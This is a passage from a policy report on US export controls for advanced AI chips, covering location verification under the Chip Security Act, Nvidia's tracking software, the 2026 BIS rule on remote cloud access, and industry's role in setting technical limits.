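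| Further mechanisms, if Commerce finds them appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

Each revision gave the Commerce Department more discretion. The June version also dropped the instructions to study workload verification and ways of altering smuggled chips. It lets the department waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness, and it rules out any reading that would require physical changes to hardware for location checks.

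The later texts also give engineers an earlier role than they had in 2022, when outsiders could formally object only after BIS issued its rule. Under the June version, Commerce starts an assessment on the day the law takes effect and consults experts in firmware, hardware security and privacy. It reports to Congress within 210 days, publishes a proposed rule within 270 and issues the final rule within a year. This gives the industry much of the technical review it requested, though companies had wanted it before any legislation.

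### Several accepted methods

The May 2025 bill required location verification on the chip itself. The 2026 versions instead accept software, hardware or physical checks, including:

- regular audits or inventories at the customer's site
- regular statements from an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- timed replies to a trusted server, which the bill calls "ping-based location verification"

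Commerce may choose different methods for different regions and companies. An American cloud company that runs its own data centre in Japan might satisfy the law with a signed statement certifying that it controls the chips at all times, including during repair and disposal, while a little-known firm in Malaysia might need to have its chips respond to pings.

In September 2026, the Georgetown think tank CSET found that the ping method was the cheapest option, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarised by Infobae. This is probably largely because it needs less labour. In the IAPS guide *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) says on-site inspections are effective but too expensive for routine use, especially as BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. Video inspections cost less, but a dishonest owner could stage them or fake the footage with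 AI. Avellar suggests using the ping method first and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

IAPS's cost estimates for the delay method vary. Transformer reports an estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The earlier estimate of less than $1 million for several years must have assumed far fewer servers or cheaper ones. A demonstration on H100s used rented cloud servers, so a regulator may not have to build its own. Even $12.5 million a year is only about 0.25% of the lower estimate for the value of chips diverted in 2024.

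Chip engineers have proposed another check that needs no landmarks. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, one engineer describes systems that regularly contact their neighbours. The owner learns whether the systems are still together, but not where they are. This reveals less about the customer than a ping does. It would catch a smuggler who took some of the systems, but not one who moved a whole cluster of 10,000 chips to China.

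Rehman, who writes as a layperson, objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits, which could fall on fixed dates. An owner who knows the date can bring in equipment or remove it. Nuclear inspectors make surprise visits for this reason. The text sets no schedule, so Commerce could require surprise visits for chips too.

The Chip Security Act was still waiting for a final vote in early December 2026. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) records that the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed separate defence bills by mid-October. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate bill included the Act and that Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, would work to keep such provisions in the final text. Negotiators had not settled that text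 when The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* described lawmakers' efforts to attach the Act.

### Objections to tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, wrote in March 2026 that the requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The H100 demonstration partly addresses this concern. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, adds that Nvidia's documents show the necessary key is already in its processors. This evidence shows that the basic measurement is feasible, but not how well a system would work across many countries with owners who have a reason to cheat.

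**Security.** In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer warned that chips with backdoors (hidden ways to get in) or kill switches (ways to disable a chip remotely) would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The delay method needs neither, because the chip only signs a number. But software that answers outside requests gives attackers another target, and operators of sensitive systems may want no outside connection. The June 2026 text requires Commerce to examine whether new mechanisms would introduce vulnerabilities.

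The June text of the Chip Security Act would not require kill switches, but its clause on them does not ban them either. The clause says that nothing in the section may be construed to direct the Commerce Secretary to require them. The text also preserves the Secretary's other powers under export law. Supporters sometimes claim more legal protection than this. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, for example, states that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

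**Privacy.** A timed reply reveals a chip's rough distance but not the customer's data. The bill also allows Commerce to keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip, which is a larger concern. That record would be commercially sensitive and could interest foreign intelligence services. Some countries also restrict what data may leave their territory, and the June text requires Commerce to explain how the rules would apply there.

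Foreign trust is harder to address through engineering. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, an unsigned article, warns that a government mandate to track chips would look like deepening American control over the technology, even if companies have good commercial reasons to track them. China's questions to Nvidia in July 2025 about supposed backdoors in the H20 suggest how a rival can exploit such fears. Huawei would benefit if buyers turned away from American chips.

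Supporters reply that tracking could make American chips easier to buy. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* argues that accurate location reports could reduce the burden on owners by letting them prove that their chips have not gone to restricted buyers. The bill likewise asks Commerce to recommend where it could relax controls on chips that have such mechanisms. Looser controls would help an honest data-centre company in Malaysia, which might otherwise struggle to buy chips, but would offer less to buyers in countries that already receive chips freely.

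Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Transformer in 2025 that location checks make sense only if the US government wants to restrict China's access to chips. The US later approved H200 sales to China, which weakened that premise but did not remove it, because Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

### What Nvidia said and what it built

Accounts conflict over what Nvidia said about whether chips could be tracked. Former congressional staff members told the news site Semafor that Nvidia had said in 2025 that the tracking provision could not be carried out. According to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), which reposts the story, the company said that tracking would need entirely new technology and would be easy to fool.

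Foster gave MIT Technology Review a different account in November 2026. He said that in technical discussions Nvidia's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Foster sponsors the bill and the former staff members are anonymous, so neither account is strong evidence by itself. Both could be true if they refer to different meetings or different standards of reliability. It is easier to estimate which country a chip is in when its owner cooperates than to get a trustworthy answer when the owner is hiding something.

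Nvidia's products are better evidence than either conversation. In December 2025 the company confirmed to Reuters that it had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in, partly from how long the chip took to communicate with Nvidia's servers. It made the tool, Fleet Intelligence, generally available in May 2026, describing it on its technical blog as a way to monitor and optimise large groups of chips (NVIDIA, 2026).

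The customer installs a small open-source program on its servers. The program reads data such as temperature, power use and location, and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The program cannot change how a chip works or turn it off. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that the program supports three generations of chips but gives cryptographic proof of identity only for the two newest, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Reports from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, are therefore easier to dispute, although the earlier H100 demonstration suggests that this limit comes from the product rather than the chips.

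At first, the tool was optional. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, concluded that it was unlikely to work against smuggling because operators could decline to use it. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that Nvidia had begun requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips.

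On 30 November Nvidia went further and said it would require some specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia also promised to visit customers after delivery.

The timing suggests political pressure. The next day, Huang was due to begin answering questions from congressional committees about how advanced Nvidia chips had reached China. American and Singaporean authorities were investigating suspected diversion by Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had bought billions of dollars of Nvidia chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. After the first session, a lawmaker said Huang had acknowledged that some chips had been diverted to China, according to a report in The Standard.

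Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is fewer than the number supposedly smuggled to China in 2024, and it includes only chips whose owners installed the software. Nvidia has not said when the new requirement begins. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed penalties either. Nvidia could refuse to supply a customer that breaks the rules, but that would do little to deter a shell company that plans to disappear after one delivery.

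Nvidia can change the terms of this policy at any time, and they do not bind competitors such as AMD. By contrast, violating the Chip Security Act would count as violating export law, and BIS could demand the information it needs to keep its record.

### Metering, licensing and throttling

Even a perfect location check would not stop a smuggled chip from running. Foster has said he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require an advanced chip to have a licence to operate and to verify that licence before connecting. His 2025 plan included this idea, but it did not become a requirement.

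Engineers could combine such licences with metering, in which a chip counts its own operations. A regulator could then compare the count with the training compute a developer reports, a figure no government can now check independently. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power. But engineers built them for debugging, and software can reach them through the chip's firmware, so a dishonest owner might alter the readings.

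Petrie has proposed a stronger design, with thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip. Each block would hold a usage allowance that falls as the chip works, and would stop part of the chip when the allowance ran out. A block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, and an H100 has 80 billion. With 10,000 blocks:

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ (80 × 10⁹) = 0.5% of the chip's transistors

The blocks therefore need little space, but they are hard to protect from an owner who has the chip in a laboratory and plenty of time. Petrie and colleagues have also described a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof case, which would monitor everything entering and leaving the AI chip. One strong case is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but if it fails, the whole control fails. Nobody has published measurements of how much the guarantee processor would slow the AI chip.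 Ansari rates on-chip metering as technically plausible but still needing research and development.

A chip could also limit how many other chips it connects to, which would let an owner run models but not assemble a large training cluster. The interconnect condition of 2022 had a similar aim.

Throttling is less drastic than switching a chip off. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an A100 and restricted different parts of its memory system. Making its shared cache respond eight times more slowly cut the speed of text generation by about 80% but hardly affected prompt processing. Shrinking the cache had roughly the opposite effect. A regulator could in principle restrict one kind of work and leave the other alone, which is not possible with a limit on total processing performance. Ma and Forzani tested the designs only in simulation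 and assumed that neither the owner nor an AI model could alter the hardware.

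## Cloud reporting and the 2026 rule on remote access

A company in Shanghai can rent a thousand H100s in a Malaysian data centre, send its training program over the internet and download the finished model. The chips stay at the address on the export licence, so they would pass any location check. For years it was unclear whether US export law applied to such a rental. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that requires a licence for remote access above a set amount of computing power.

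### A service, not an export

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods, software and technology that someone ships or transmits. A customer who rents computing power receives only the results of its own program. BIS therefore concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that renting out computing power was a service outside the regulations. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

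That advice became important for AI after October 2022, when Chinese companies could no longer buy the best chips but could still rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose up the list of chip importers as operators there built data centres to serve Chinese customers. The article says smugglers probably took some of the chips to China, but suggests there was little reason to smuggle them when renting appeared to be legal.

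The 2023 revision of the chip limits required a licence for advanced chips sent to a third country "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company clearly needed a licence to buy chips for itself. It was much less clear whether a Malaysian company needed one to buy its own chips and rent them to Chinese companies.

### Proposals to check cloud customers

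In his 2021 plan, Saif Khan suggested that cloud companies check customers who made very large purchases. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a fuller scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Banks use know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who a client is and who owns it. Egan and Heim wanted the US government to require similar checks from cloud companies, but only for customers who rented enough computing power to develop a leading model. The companies would keep records and report high-risk customers, and the government would adjust the threshold as the largest models grew.

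Egan and Heim also thought that a government could control rented chips more precisely than sold ones. A cloud company can cap a customer's use or suspend its access at any time, while a seller cannot take back a chip after delivery. On this view, a Chinese company that rents chips abroad is more exposed to US policy than one that has smuggled chips into China, and the US would lose that advantage if it banned renting completely.

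*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Egan, Tim Fist and others, proposed a wider role for cloud companies. Besides keeping records, they would protect the models on their machines, check customers' claims about their work and cut off customers who broke the rules.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a version of the KYC scheme. It would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers' identities, using details such as names, addresses, payment methods and IP addresses, and to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce based the proposal on emergency powers against malicious cyber activity, so it didn't have to decide whether renting a chip was an export. Commerce had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order that called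 for the reports on AI training.

### What a cloud company can observe

A cloud company already knows who pays the bill, which chips the customer uses and for how many hours. It can usually also measure power use and the traffic between servers. *Governing Through the Cloud* argued that this non-confidential information can show how much compute a customer has used and whether it was for training a model or running one.

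Chip-hours set a ceiling on the amount of work. Suppose a customer rents 5,000 H100s for 60 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. At the chips' peak speed with 16-bit numbers, the work cannot exceed:

7.2 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × (990 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

With 8-bit numbers, the ceiling is twice as high but still below 10²⁶ operations. The cloud company can therefore be sure, without seeing the customer's code, that this customer did not reach 10²⁶ operations on its machines.

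Network traffic can indicate what type of work chips are doing. Typically, it is heavy and regular during a large training run, and rises and falls with demand when the chips are used to answer users' requests. However, a customer could try to disguise a training run.

The cloud company has much less information about the purpose of the work. The customer's code, data and model weights are often trade secrets and may include personal information, so contracts usually forbid the company from inspecting them, and some customers also encrypt them. A company that respects these limits can tell that a customer trained a large model but not whether the model was for translation or missile design. It also cannot see what the same customer is doing on another company's machines.

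A customer's identity is easy to record but hard to verify. A shell company in Singapore can provide a real address and a working bank account without revealing that its owner is in Beijing. KYC proposals therefore cover who owns and controls a customer as well as its name.

### From a warning to a licence

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would abandon the diffusion framework and issued a policy statement on cloud services. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS regarded sales to data-centre operators as a red flag if the operators would train AI models for companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. An exporter has to resolve such a warning sign before going ahead. BIS said it was concerned that the models might serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

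A red flag requires an exporter to investigate but does not limit the number of chips it can sell. If the exporter found that the Chinese customer ran a shopping website and had no military links, the sale could go ahead.

The Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Michael Lawler introduced in 2025, would have dealt with the legal question directly by bringing remote access within US export controls. Lawler told Congress that existing "physical export controls" let China "access our tech through the cloud", according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. The House passed the bill, by 369 votes to 22 according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a post on a technology vendor's blog. BIS supported the bill, but it had not become law by late November 2026.

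Meanwhile, BIS used its existing powers in narrower ways. Under the January 2026 policy on H200 sales (Federal Register, 2026), a Chinese buyer had to run "rigorous" KYC checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. In guidance of 31 May, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that the licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies still applied. It also assured genuine data-centre operators that they did not have to stop ongoing activity if they otherwise complied with the regulations.

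### What the November rule requires

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses the term "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", after an executive order changed the government's vocabulary. The technical definition of a controlled chip did not change.

The rule's main control applies to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. It works in four steps:

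1. Before shipping advanced chips to a foreign data centre, the exporter finds out how much computing power the centre will provide to such companies.
2. If the exporter knows that the total will exceed 12 million aggregate TPP (total processing performance), it needs a licence. BIS reviews each application case by case.
3. After delivery, the duty extends to whoever holds the chips. An operator that later starts to provide more than 12 million needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original import.
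4. An operator that was already above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions".

The data centre's location does not matter as long as it is outside the United States. A German data centre may need a licence to serve a Chinese company's office in Singapore, but it does not need one under this control to serve a French company's office in Shanghai. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the new restrictions applied to data centres in embargoed countries. Such a rule would have added little, because exporters already needed licences for those destinations.

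According to the National Law Review article, the rule does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in an American data centre, because those chips have not been exported. Commerce's 2024 proposal would have covered many of these rentals, but only by requiring American cloud companies to identify and report their customers.

BIS also tried to close two other routes. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. American-owned recipients are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports that include the buyer, quantity and TPP. Foreign factories also have fewer ways now to show that a chip from a Chinese designer falls outside the controls.

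### How many chips make 12 million TPP

The National Law Review article divides the threshold by the TPP of common products. For the H100, which it puts at 15,832:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
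| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The 758 H100s would fit in 95 eight-chip servers and draw about one megawatt before cooling. In May 2025, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. WilmerHale calls the new threshold notably low, because the diffusion framework would have let a single buyer import more than twice as much computing power in a year without a licence.

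The two limits have different purposes, however. The framework's exception did not cover companies with headquarters in China, while the new threshold applies to what those companies and others from embargoed countries may rent. A data centre with a million H100s needs no licence under this control if it rents no more than 757 of them to the companies the rule targets.

The threshold uses TPP, which doesn't measure memory bandwidth, so the H100 and H200 count equally even though the H200 has faster memory. The H20 appears not to count at all because it falls outside the entry for controlled chips, so a data centre could rent out any number of H20s for inference under this rule.

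### Capacity and work done

TPP is a rate, so the threshold limits how much computing power a customer can use at any moment. It does not limit how long the customer can use it. With the 30% utilisation assumed earlier for H100s, the largest cluster below the threshold could perform the following work in 90 days:

757 × (990 × 10¹²) × 0.30 × (7.776 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about a sixth of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk. Running continuously, the same cluster would reach 10²⁵ after about 17 months and 10²⁶ after about 14 years. The rule therefore makes it impractical to train one of the largest models on a single rented cluster without a licence.

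Smaller but still capable models remain possible. DeepSeek-V3's training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s:

2,788,000 ÷ 757 ≈ 3,680 hours, or about five months

A Chinese developer that matched DeepSeek's efficiency could thus repeat that training in five months on rented chips without exceeding the threshold. DeepSeek took about two months on a larger cluster.

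The threshold also does not depend on how long the chips are rented, so it does not track the amount of computation done. A Chinese company can rent 757 H100s for a year, using about 6.6 million chip-hours, without anyone needing a licence under this control. Renting 800 for one day requires a licence, though it uses only 19,200 chip-hours.

Limiting capacity still makes practical sense. An exporter has to decide before shipping, when nobody can measure the work yet, and a contract normally specifies how many chips the customer may use. A limit also slows training, which is a handicap for a company competing with developers who release new models every few months. For inference, a limit restricts how many users a company can serve at once, though only roughly, because memory bandwidth varies.

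A limit on total computation is still feasible for rented chips. For example, a limit of 10²⁴ operations per quarter equals about 935,000 H100-hours at 30% utilisation, which a cloud company could check against its own bills. BIS could combine such a limit with the current threshold to cover customers who stay just below the threshold for a long time.

### Which data centres count together

If the limit applied to each building separately, an operator could avoid it by spreading a customer's computing over several. BIS therefore adds up the computing power in "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from a law firm, describes these as sites with a network that lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital connection is enough to link sites, and none of the law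 firms' summaries mentions a minimum speed, although speed determines how well separate sites can train one model together.

The summaries also differ on whether the three functions are joined by "and" or "or". Morrison Foerster and Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) use "and", while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) uses "or". The difference matters because cloud companies routinely copy data between cities as a backup. If that alone were enough to link two sites, almost all of a large cloud company's data centres would count as one.

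It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all of them together. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. WilmerHale reads the rule as combining the access of all the companies it targets. On that reading, ten unrelated Chinese start-ups with 80 H100s each would put a data centre over the limit, though none could train a large model alone.

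The reverse case is harder to detect. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators, or 3,500 in total. It could run a separate job at each, such as generating synthetic data, and combine the results later. Each operator would see a customer below the threshold. Nobody would see the total unless the operators shared their records or BIS learned of the customer's exports in some other way.

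### Checks on the customer's customers

Chip sellers now have to check the customers of the data centres they supply. According to the National Law Review article, an exporter should obtain the results of the data centre's KYC checks and be able to show them to BIS. The checks must establish whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls each customer. If a data centre refuses or is unable to provide enough information, BIS applies the EAR's broad definition of knowledge and presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use, unless the exporter can resolve the doubt.

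BIS also considers whom a data centre's customer serves. Greenberg Traurig explains that a data centre may fall within the control if an American or European customer trains, helps to train or supplies models for a Chinese company. The operator knows who its customer is and how many chips are involved, but the customer's contract with a Chinese company is normally private, so the operator will have to rely largely on written assurances.

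An older test applies at the same time. As BIS now interprets a provision from 2023, an exporter already needed a licence if a Chinese company was a data centre's main remote user, with more than 50% of its computing power. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that earlier in November Nvidia had told operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. Nvidia's condition roughly matches this older test, but it does not guarantee compliance with the new one:

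| Data centre | Rented to a Chinese company | Share of the total | Aggregate TPP rented | Test that requires a licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 600 H100s | 60% | 9.5 million | The older 50% test |
| 100,000 H100s | 49,000 H100s | 49% | 776 million | The new threshold |

A percentage is a poor measure of what a customer can do, because the same share can mean a few servers or one of the largest clusters in the world. The new threshold corrects this. Keeping the percentage test as well still makes sense if it is aimed at data centres that exist mainly to serve a Chinese company.

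### The exemption for recommender systems

A data centre needs no licence for computing power that it provides only for a "commercial recommender system", as long as the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Online shops and social media companies use such systems to choose which products or videos to show. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could help companies such as ByteDance, which depend on recommendations and also develop large AI models.

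The exemption for recommendation systems is also the hardest part of the rule to verify. BIS requires the system to be designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest content. Greenberg Traurig notes that a system loses the exemption if it generates new text, images or software, even if it also makes recommendations. But the chips are general-purpose, so a customer could run recommendations during the day and train a language model at night, and its bill would be the same as if it had only run recommendations.

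Traffic and power readings can help distinguish training from inference, so they might expose a large training run. They are less useful for checking the exemption because companies train recommender systems too. To be certain, the operator would have to inspect the customer's software, which the privacy-conscious proposals of 2024 tried to avoid. BIS could accept some risk of cheating to reduce the burden on ordinary commerce, but the exemption still depends on the customer telling the truth.

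### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". Its legal argument relies on the physical chip, because US law continues to apply to an American chip in a foreign data centre. If a Malaysian operator starts to rent its chips to a Chinese company above the threshold, BIS regards that change of end use as an in-country transfer, although the chips have not moved or changed hands.

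The argument is strongest for new sales, where the rule works like BIS's earlier end-use controls, such as the one on supercomputers. It is less certain for chips an operator already owns, because the licence then depends on a service the operator provides. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not clearly identify which prohibition a licence would lift for operators who were already renting out more than the threshold. BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act also makes its position harder to defend, since it suggests the agency thought it needed a new law.

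BIS's most controversial claim is that the 2023 provision already covered data centres with a Chinese company as their main remote user. It now says that companies that violated the provision should report themselves. Operators had reason to believe they were not covered, because BIS's published advice treated computing power as a service. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier arrangements "contestable". Operators who relied on BIS's advice must now either report themselves or hope that BIS will not pursue the matter.

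### An agency that did not write its own rule

In its press release, BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. BIS normally writes export regulations itself. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

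WilmerHale took the statement as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for diverting chips. Global News reports that Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a confrontation with China.

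BIS's announcement does not mention any engineers or advisory committee. The rule lists the head of BIS's AI and computing division as the contact for technical questions, and it uses TPP, the agency's own measure. Whoever wrote the rule evidently knew the existing system of chip controls, but neither detail shows whether anyone calculated what 12 million TPP could accomplish in a month or a year.

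Politicians reacted mainly to the rule's aim. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, called the rule "an important step". China's foreign ministry called it economic coercion and promised to protect the country's interests. The law firms focused on the rule's thresholds and definitions, which will determine what their clients have to do.

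### What the rule took from earlier proposals

The customer checks closely resemble Egan and Heim's scheme, since both use a compute threshold and consider ownership. The drafters may have worked from Egan and Heim's paper, or they may have drawn on banking directly, as Egan and Heim did when they borrowed KYC. Treasury knows banking well from its work on sanctions and money laundering.

Egan and Heim wanted a threshold that would identify developers of the most advanced models and spare everyone else. The cluster threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order had a similar aim and came to about 1.6 billion TPP at 16 bits, more than 130 times the 2026 rule's figure. The 2026 rule applies to far smaller customers because it is meant to keep computing power from Chinese companies in general. Its threshold is also fixed, so customers will need fewer chips to reach it as chips improve.

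The rule makes less use of what cloud companies can observe. As the law firms describe it, operators do not have to send BIS regular records of chip-hours or report unusually large training runs. BIS will receive monthly reports on chips sent to American-owned companies in the five new countries, but these cover the sale and not how the chips are later used. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can add location data. Neither source would reveal that a customer had spent a year training a model just below the threshold.

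The case-by-case review could bring the rule closer to the 2024 proposals. BIS might grant a licence on condition that the operator records chip-hours, allows inspections and suspends any customer who breaks the terms. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS has not explained which factors it will consider. BIS also has not explained what happens to a data centre that applies but gets no answer within 90 days. Outsiders can raise these points until 19 January 2027, but existing operators need their licences just four weeks after that, so most will have to apply before BIS has revised anything.

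## Where export-control agencies get hardware expertise

Whoever sets a limit such as 12 million TPP has to know what that much computing power can train, how soon faster chips will arrive and how a customer might get around the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can ask several groups of people, but many of them have a stake in the answer.

| Source of advice | What it knows best | What it tends to want | How fast it works |
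|---|---|---|---|
| Technical advisory committees | Current products and what exporters can measure | Workable rules and fewer lost sales | Quarterly meetings; changes can take nearly two years |
| Public comments | How a rule affects the people it binds | Clearer or looser rules, mostly | BIS took a year to answer those on the 2022 chip limits |
| Company briefings and lobbying | Unreleased products, costs and customers | Sales | Days |
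| Defense, Energy and State departments | Military uses, intelligence and diplomacy | Fewer risky exports | During each licence review |
| Independent analysts | Published specifications and training methods | Influence, often for tighter controls | Days to months |

### The technical advisory committees

Industry advises BIS on export limits through six technical advisory committees. They operate under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a general law on outside groups that advise the government. The Information Systems committee covers electronics, computers and telecommunications, so its scope includes AI chips.

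According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee Charter* (2025), the committee advises on technical specifications, changes to the control list, new regulations, and whether foreign companies already sell comparable products. It can have up to 60 members, who must qualify for a Secret security clearance. The bureau doesn't pay them or cover their travel. It expects the committee to cost $53,182 a year, including about a third of one employee's time.

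BIS chooses the industry members from companies that make products it controls or may control (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)*). In a recruitment notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2019) excluded registered foreign agents and anyone representing a company that a foreign government controls, but not people whose employers would lose sales because of export controls. Under the charter, members from outside government serve as "representatives", who speak for an interest, rather than as special government employees, who must follow federal conflict-of-interest law. A chip company's engineer who argues for a higher limit is therefore doing a representative's job, and BIS has to treat the argument as evidence from an interested party.

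The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee; Notice of Partially Closed Meeting* describes a typical arrangement, with an open session on the first day and a closed one on the second. Members must keep their deliberations confidential. This lets companies discuss unreleased products, but it also prevents outsiders from finding out whether anyone on the committee warned BIS in 2022 about chips with slower links. Outsiders also cannot easily check which companies have seats, because BIS's *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee (ISTAC)* page has "Coming soon" in place of the members' names.

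### What one meeting changed

The open sessions leave a better record. In November 2012, industry members presented proposals for the next round of talks in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that agrees common lists of dual-use goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee (ISTAC) Minutes of Meeting* (2012) can be compared with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2014), the rule that put the results of those talks into US law:

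| Industry proposal, November 2012 | US rule, August 2014 |
|---|---|
| End the controls on supercomputer hardware | Not adopted |
| Failing that, raise the performance limit | Limit raised from 3.0 to 8.0 weighted teraflops |
| End the controls on magnetic tape recorders for instruments | Adopted |
| Raise the limits for analogue-to-digital converters | One limit raised from 500 million to 1 billion words per second |
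| Replace "pulse" with "pulse-modulated signal" | Adopted |
| End the control on microprocessor technology | Control kept, but one limit doubled |

Weighted teraflops are the unit of adjusted peak performance, the formula for supercomputers that BIS adopted in 2006. It multiplies a machine's speed with 64-bit numbers by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. For an ordinary machine, the new limit was therefore:

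8.0 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 27 trillion operations per second

The old limit was equivalent to 10 trillion. The rule changing it came 21 months after the meeting. The similarities suggest that the committee had influence but do not prove it, because BIS attributed the changes to the Wassenaar agreement, and other governments may have made the same proposals. BIS directly credited a committee member for only one change, which replaced "or" with "of" in one paragraph.

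The industry had a commercial interest in ending the supercomputer controls, but it also had a technical argument. Henry Brandt, who presented the proposal, said that nearly every part of a supercomputer was already free of controls except the proprietary links between its processors. Standard network equipment was catching up with those links, so companies could build uncontrolled clusters of similar performance.

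The minutes also show how hard it is for experts to anticipate new uses. Brandt explained why the formula ignored numbers shorter than 64 bits by imagining a very fast computer that used 63-bit numbers. The formula would give it an adjusted peak performance of zero, but he thought nobody would build it, because existing software would not run correctly and development would cost too much. He concluded that shorter numbers were too imprecise for the applications that concerned governments. That was reasonable for scientific simulation, but researchers trained AlexNet that same year, and a decade later BIS was setting limits on 16-bit arithmetic.

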